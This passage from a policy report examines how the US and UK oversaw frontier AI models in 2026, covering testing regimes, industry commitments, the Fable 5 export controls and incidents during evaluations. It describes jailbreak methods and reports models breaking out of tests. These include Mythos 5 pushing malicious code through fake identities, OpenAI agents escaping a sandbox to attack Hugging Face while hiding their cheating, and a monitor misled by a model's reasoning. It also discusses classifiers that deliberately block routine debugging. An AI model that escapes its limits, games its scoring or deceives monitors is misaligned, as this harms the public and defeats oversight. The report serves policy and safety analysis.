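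The framework may have changed little. On the morning of the briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was likely to mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, it would mainly give the NSA and other security agencies a formal role in a process that CAISI had been running.

### What Anthropic promised in June

Anthropic made its own commitments on 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted the export controls on its models. They appear at the end of Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and combine work it was already doing with new offers:

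- **Early access.** When a model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, government partners get both the model and its safeguards before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff work alongside the testers.
- **Warnings.** If Anthropic finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it investigates and notifies officials quickly, then lets them test the repair. Officials also see its reports on attackers before publication, and the company takes part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
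- **Staff and computing power.** Dedicated teams work on the government's research priorities, and Anthropic provides computing power for government tests.
- **A common standard.** The company works with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic specified the kinds of help it would provide, but not how many days of early access or how much computing power it would give, or how soon it would report a jailbreak. It also did not say what information about users, if any, a warning to officials would contain. Naming a user who has been trying to attack hospitals, for example, would make a warning more useful but also intrude more on that person's privacy.

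The word "significant" also needs a clearer definition. The government had imposed the export controls after learning of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it.

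A jailbreak would score high on the severity scale if it worked on the first try, helped with many kinds of attack and was already circulating online. The score would be low if an expert needed hours of retries to get only what a weaker model would have provided anyway. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. If the government accepted the same scale, it and Anthropic would be using the same criteria when they disagreed about a jailbreak's severity.

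Anthropic published these commitments on the day the controls ended, so they were probably not entirely voluntary. But much of their content was older. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had spent ten weeks advising on the administration's new approach. It also wants the rules to become law and apply equally to its competitors, which would remove the disadvantage of having volunteered.

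### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, is not among the signatories.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for cybersecurity risks, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls independently, and a board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The clause about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

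The accord gives government testers no role and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies.

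The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. By then SpaceX appeared on the list in place of xAI. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company committed to the following:

| By | What each company should have done |
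|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor and published a timetable for building technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls, and tried to convene a board committee to review compliance |

The wording is loose in places. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting. They must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and hold its board meeting a month later, before the auditor had found anything to report.

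Each company will also choose its own auditor and write its own minimum standards. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors check the accounts against rules that somebody else wrote. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would help. None of the deadlines requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

The task force adopted a charter on 15 October, giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), but not on data privacy.

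On 9 October the task force also said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. The word "must" is surprising because the system is otherwise voluntary, and the story mentions no law or penalty behind it.

### Britain's access depends on Washington

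The British government has its own understandings with American developers. In February 2025, when ministers renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), they announced an agreement with Anthropic, largely about using AI in public services and science. AISI's access to new models depends on this kind of cooperation and, as became clear in 2026, on the US government.

The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without British testing, which was consistent with that request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that companies could again give the British early access. The Straits Times relayed the report, but the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters' questions, so the Telegraph is the only source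 for the reversal.

The request shows how fragile voluntary access can be. Without early access, British officials would have had to wait for the release or rely on whatever American testers chose to tell them, and CAISI had stopped publishing by then. Other allies have less information. According to Axios, the people who described the August framework did not know whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

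### Objections, and the administration's reasons

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as the vice president made clear on the day of the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In the June order, Trump presents regulation as a threat to American innovation and therefore to the country's lead in AI. There is also a practical case for cooperation. Companies have been handing over unreleased models with the safeguards removed and lending engineers to help with the tests. A company that feared a penalty might give officials only what the law required.

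The companies have a patchy record of keeping the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The new arrangements are more detailed, but outsiders will find most of them just as hard to check.

The secrecy of the government's framework for evaluating AI models has drawn the widest criticism. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know how the government vets models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that wants enforceable rules, argued, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from both left and right was calling for the framework to be published.

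A White House official told Axios that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. The administration is free to keep the framework private, but the official's remark doesn't explain why it should. There is a much better case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the government fears most. Those risks don't apply to the length of a review, the rules for handling a company's model or the qualifications of a trusted partner, so the government could publish those and keep the tests classified.

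Smaller developers that officials have not briefed may not join because they do not know what joining would involve, Semafor reported. According to Nolan, companies that work with open-weight models are unsure whether they could submit one for review, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Being left out could also help companies that are trying to catch up, because they would have fewer reviews to get through. Whether exclusion helps or hurts more probably depends on whether hospitals, banks and government departments start asking for proof of a review before they buy.

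Critics also disagree about whether the system is too weak or too strong. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models narrowly or the review is too short to find the risks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the system as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's rules.

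Both objections are partly right, but about different companies. A large developer that sells to the government, and has watched officials restrict a competitor's models, would find it risky to refuse a review. A small or foreign developer could ignore the framework, and U.S. officials might never contact it unless its model did something alarming. So the gaps in the framework's coverage are likely to be among the developers that officials know least about.

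The NSA's role raises a separate problem, which is that no outside expert would be able to catch its mistakes. Under the executive order, the NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as also giving the director the final decision on whether a particular model has reached it. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, for example, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the benchmark's own designers would decide whether it had worked.

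Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objects to the choice of agency, arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA also uses these models to search its own networks for flaws, so it has its own interest in how they develop.

There are good reasons to involve it anyway. Few other bodies know as much about how foreign states attack computer systems. The director must also consult other officials, and a developer whose model is labeled "covered" is invited, but not required, to share it. The more serious worry is that a model that should be labeled is missed, because its developer may then take the government's silence as reassurance.

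The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order does not provide. A second assessor would add time and cost to a review that lasts 30 days at most. The centres do not depend on AI developers for money, which is an advantage over an auditor hired by the developer. But the Defense Department funds the centres and also oversees the NSA, whose work they would be checking, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies.

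## What does government testing find, what does it miss, and what harm can it do?

Government testers have found dozens of weaknesses in unreleased models, and developers have fixed at least some of them. But no test can prove that a model is safe, because a model that fails a task today may manage it next month with a better prompt. Testing can also do harm. In July 2026, during tests by the British government, models targeted real software developers on the open internet. Several companies also disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests.

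### Two kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions. The developer switches off the safety classifiers, and testers give the model hard tasks and the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests of this kind.

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to make the protected version of a model do something it should refuse. Testers reword and disguise forbidden requests, as an attacker would, and record how often they succeed and how much work it takes.

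Governments need the results of both capability and safeguard tests. A capability test of Mythos 5 also covers Fable 5, because they share an underlying model, but only a safeguard test can show how much of that capability the public can use through Fable. However, a weak model could fail a safeguard test badly and still pose little danger.

### What the testers found

AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Its safeguard testing included 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, and at least one succeeded against every model, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. AISI kept the models anonymous, so a hospital choosing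 between two of them cannot tell which has the stronger safeguards.

Published results for named models are scarcer. AISI found several ways to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. British and American testers later used false notes and ciphers to get past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and the company fixed the weaknesses.

CAISI's most recent known work of this kind concerns Fable 5. After Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Since CAISI no longer publishes its research, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of CAISI's judgment.

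### How a classifier decides what to block

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find the flaws in a program.

Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these extra refusals the safety margin. For example, if a programmer asks Fable 5 why her login page keeps crashing, a cautious classifier might block the question because it is close to security work, even though it is almost certainly innocent. Anthropic would then notify her and send the question to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

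The margin leaves room for error. An attacker who fools the classifier slightly gets an answer from inside the margin, which is of little use, and has to fool it by much more to get anything dangerous.

Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and the new classifier blocks even more routine coding and debugging. This hinders honest customers, and probably the water company's engineer more than most, because her ordinary work looks so much like an attacker's. She could use Mythos for that work only if Anthropic accepted her employer's application.

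### How bad is a jailbreak?

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers only from inside the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said on 30 June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It expects people to find lesser ones, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

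The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies would score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models can already do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | One narrow target | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
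| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already available online |

A jailbreak's score could change even if the jailbreak stayed the same. Its capability gain falls as weaker models improve, and its discoverability rises sharply if someone posts it on a public forum. Amazon's technique would have scored low for capability gain, since every weaker model that Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit.

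The draft has no formula for combining the four scores. Officials and a developer could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose testers try 300 prompts against a safeguard and it blocks every one. The safeguard could still fail about 1% of the time.

Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction *p* of attempts, and the result of one attempt does not affect the chances of another. The probability of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is then (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* is 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a safeguard with a 1% failure rate would pass this test about one time in twenty. If testers see no failures in 300 attempts, they can rule out failure rates above about 1% at the usual 95% level of confidence, but not lower ones. More generally, dividing three by the number of attempts without a failure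 gives the approximate rate above which they can rule out failure rates. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that it blocks all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. If the safeguard blocked 99.9% of attempts, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for the same chance. This is an improvement, but an attacker can send prompts automatically.

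Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be much higher or lower than 63%. A classifier that detects a disguise will probably block it every time, so repeating it a hundred times achieves very little. But a disguise that works once will probably work again, and attackers can learn from each refusal. The developer can also learn from these attempts, and may close an account after a run of blocked requests.

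The 300 clean trials have a similar weakness, because they cover only the kinds of prompt the testers thought of. If nobody tried a cipher, the trials provide no evidence about ciphers.

An attempt that gets through may also yield very little, because the answer might fall inside the safety margin or leave out the details that matter. An attack usually requires several answers. If it required three, and each needed its own bypass with a 1% chance of success, the attacker would need about 300 attempts on average, which would give developers more time to notice the account. A universal jailbreak is so serious because one success lets the attacker get all the other answers without finding a new bypass for each.

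### What testing misses

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model's success on a test, such as breaking into a network, puts a lower bound on its abilities. A model that fails may still be capable of the task, because the testers may have written a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early.

Government testers often have to stop early, since the American executive order gives the government 30 days at most. Developers' own checks can be much shorter. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely as an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself). The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About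 AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute still considers testing before use necessary, but wants developers to rely more on gradual release and live monitoring.

Users also keep finding better ways to prompt a model after its release, which can bring out more of its abilities. A bigger token budget can do this too. GPT-5.3 Codex improved greatly with a bigger budget and no change to its weights, so it already had the ability, and a tester with a smaller budget would have missed it.

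Test results may no longer apply after a developer changes the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview between AISI's tests. Developers also change safeguards. Anthropic replaced part of Fable 5's safeguards within about three weeks of its launch, so results from a launch-day test would have been out of date by July.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better, the results will be too reassuring. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, considered this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but its confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Government testers cannot have that evidence when they examine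 a model before its release.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. A model that concludes its targets are imaginary may attack them more readily, which is dangerous if they are real.

### Britain's July incident

In July 2026, AISI compared a new simulated network with one of its existing ones. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, each of which had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the models internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both were common practice in capability tests, since a real attacker would have internet access and might have got past the classifiers.

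AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that, in 10 of the runs, the models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The models differed sharply from one another.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions beyond the test | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

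Mythos 5 went beyond the test in about a fifth of its runs. The other five models never did, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that goes beyond the test in a quarter of its runs would still have about a one-in-thirteen chance of completing nine runs without doing so.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several fake identities to pressure a real maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left instructions and account details that agents in other runs found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

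The behaviour lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute has more than 100 technical staff but had not built monitoring to watch the tests as they ran, so it took up to three days to notice that its experiment was targeting members of the public.

AISI had given the models internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. The institute had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the test. But Mythos 5 sometimes did the same with correct instructions, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

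It is harder to establish whether the model recognised that its targets were real. One agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the software project, was more likely "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent still went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise.

AISI researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

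Newer models did better. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness was the cause, the improvement might disappear outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that everything around it is simulated. This advice seems right, because Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for saying that its surroundings were simulated.

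### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest incident came from OpenAI's own testing, without government involvement. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased research model escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI had set the agents exploit-writing tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark. The agents had weaker safeguards than the models OpenAI's customers use. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

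OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but the agents turned a shared software service into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

Most of the agents already had the answers. They continued the attack because they had read that the scoring system would also check how they had solved each task, and they were looking for ways to hide the cheating. OpenAI was using a version without this check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

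Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents obtained a limited amount of the company's private data and compromised login credentials on four other platforms. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

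Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage, and the repairs happened to wipe the message board. The staff in charge of the repairs did not know what the board was for, so testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one.

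OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The outside investigators could examine only part of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Their agreement also excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's response. The missed warnings of May and June therefore received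 no independent investigation, though they probably matter most for preventing a repeat.

Government testing before release would not have helped either, because OpenAI never planned to release this model. AISI acknowledges in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems.

### One contractor, four developers

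OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff then found a fourth, from January, in records that the review had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. The tests had been built by Irregular, the security company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra.

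Irregular's tests led to similar incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google.

| Model | What it did outside the test | Public since |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | 30 July |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | 30 July |
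| Unreleased Anthropic model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped | 30 July |
| OpenAI models | Broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target | 4 August |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Broke into another company and changed its internal systems | 5 August |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | September |
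| Gemini (Google) | Guessed login details and got into three companies' websites | September |

In Anthropic's cases, the model had no internet access according to the instructions, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A person familiar with the tests told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). An unnamed source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that Meta's model changed the other company's systems.

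Google's incident happened in May, two months before the others began to become public, but the public learned of it only in September, from a Wall Street Journal report. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping it quiet. A Google executive said that Gemini had thought the websites were part of the test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The model reportedly took no information from them (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Earlier disclosure might have led other developers to check their arrangements with Irregular before July.

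The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the testing supply chain. Four leading developers relied on the same contractor, so they were exposed to the same mistakes. Victims were also poorly placed to raise the alarm. Anthropic reached two of the organisations affected by its first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

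Faulty set-ups cannot explain everything the models did, and Anthropic changed its mind about this. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It was reassured that its newest model, which was unreleased, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. In September Anthropic (2026) reported that the model usually carried on when researchers reran parts of that attack. The first result came from a single run and was apparently luck.

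The researchers also edited the record of Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue. Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release.

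In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But these newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in the real world.

### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after working with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's technical authority on cyber threats. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI also introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause had a drawback, because it covered almost all of September, when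 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI now requires that the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored in every test or training run that uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It is writing guidance with Irregular on how to contain models during tests.

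Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It then built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- **Isolation.** Tests run without internet access by default, and staff check this before each one.
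- **A trial escape.** Under close supervision, testers first have the model try to break out of the sandbox.
- **A solvable task.** Testers confirm that the model can complete the task without going beyond its limits.
- **Clear limits.** Prompts say "You should not access the internet" and not "You do not have internet access", which can turn out to be false.
- **Live monitoring.** If a model exceeds its limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

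Live monitoring is especially important because checking transcripts afterwards can miss harmful behaviour. When Anthropic ran its after-the-fact monitors on the earlier incidents, they missed Mythos 5's behaviour. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor, itself an AI system, to treat the surroundings as simulated and the actions as harmless. The company's live monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

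Anthropic's request appears to cover government testers as well as contractors. This is reasonable, since AISI's incident involved Anthropic's model and real members of the public. But it also means a company is setting conditions for the officials who examine its products. Those officials depend on the company's goodwill because AISI has no legal power to demand a model.

Tighter isolation will also make the tests less realistic. A model without internet access cannot download a tool or look up a published flaw the way a real attacker could, so its score may understate the danger. AISI hopes to preserve some realism by controlling which parts of the internet a model can reach. This should work for downloading tools, but safely testing whether a model would deceive strangers online seems harder.

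In a letter to Meta, US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) argued that misconfigurations "are unacceptable when the stakes are this high". It called for federal standards for testing frontier models and legal requirements to contain them and disclose incidents. AISI, by contrast, said in October that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. It wants to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later become formal technical standards.

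## What happens when a government wants a model withdrawn?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about a day after officials heard that someone had got past Fable's safeguards. The government used export control law, which had never been used to restrict access to an AI model. The controls lasted 18 days. One customer sued but dropped the case before a court ruled, so it remains unclear whether the order was lawful.

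### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. It had told the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge later called the label unlawful retaliation. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, but Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. They suspected one of the additions, a South Korean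 telecoms company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on Washington Post reporting, says the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable that week, found a way around its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to the White House on a call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading developers' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios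 reported.

At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, though its older models kept working.

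### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Amazon's researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote the repairs, which required finding the flaws first. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

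Officials and Anthropic disagree about nearly everything else. The government's side comes mainly from a public post by Trump's adviser David Sacks, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), and from unnamed officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic gave its side in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and people close to the company added details.

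| Question | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It gave users the attack capabilities that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block | It found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find |
| When did they first discuss it? | Officials spent hours early on Friday asking the company to withdraw Fable | The first call came at 1 p.m. on Friday, without details |
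| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, its chief executive would neither fix the problem nor withdraw the model | No, it disputed the severity but never refused to fix anything |
| Had the government cleared the release? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and went ahead anyway | Officials had explicitly approved it |

The public evidence on severity favours Anthropic. The company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable. Several could also find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran these tests itself and chose Moussouris as its reviewer, so neither the tests nor the review is fully independent. But about 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made much the same argument. Anthropic also says that CAISI judged even the original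 safeguards extremely strong.

However, Amazon's examples were easy, so it is not surprising that weaker models could match Fable on them. The same trick might have produced much more from difficult code, such as a browser's, where the model underneath Fable is far ahead of older ones. Anthropic's announcement describes no test of this. It is also unclear what the other companies told officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five others found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber capabilities, but gives no technical details. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If officials had seen something worse, their case was stronger than it looks.

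Both accounts of the refusal may be partly true. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first responded that this was "not a real issue", and Anthropic agrees that it argued the jailbreak was minor. But Anthropic could not have repaired the safeguards in 90 minutes, since the new classifier took about two weeks. The only way to satisfy officials that afternoon was to withdraw the models. Anthropic could have paused Fable for a weekend while it investigated, and a company that had warned so strongly about Mythos might have been expected to. Officials would have persuaded Anthropic more easily if they had told it what the threat was.

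Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the problem would make the model less useful to defenders. She was largely right. The new classifier stops Amazon's technique, but it also blocks routine debugging more often.

### More than one reason

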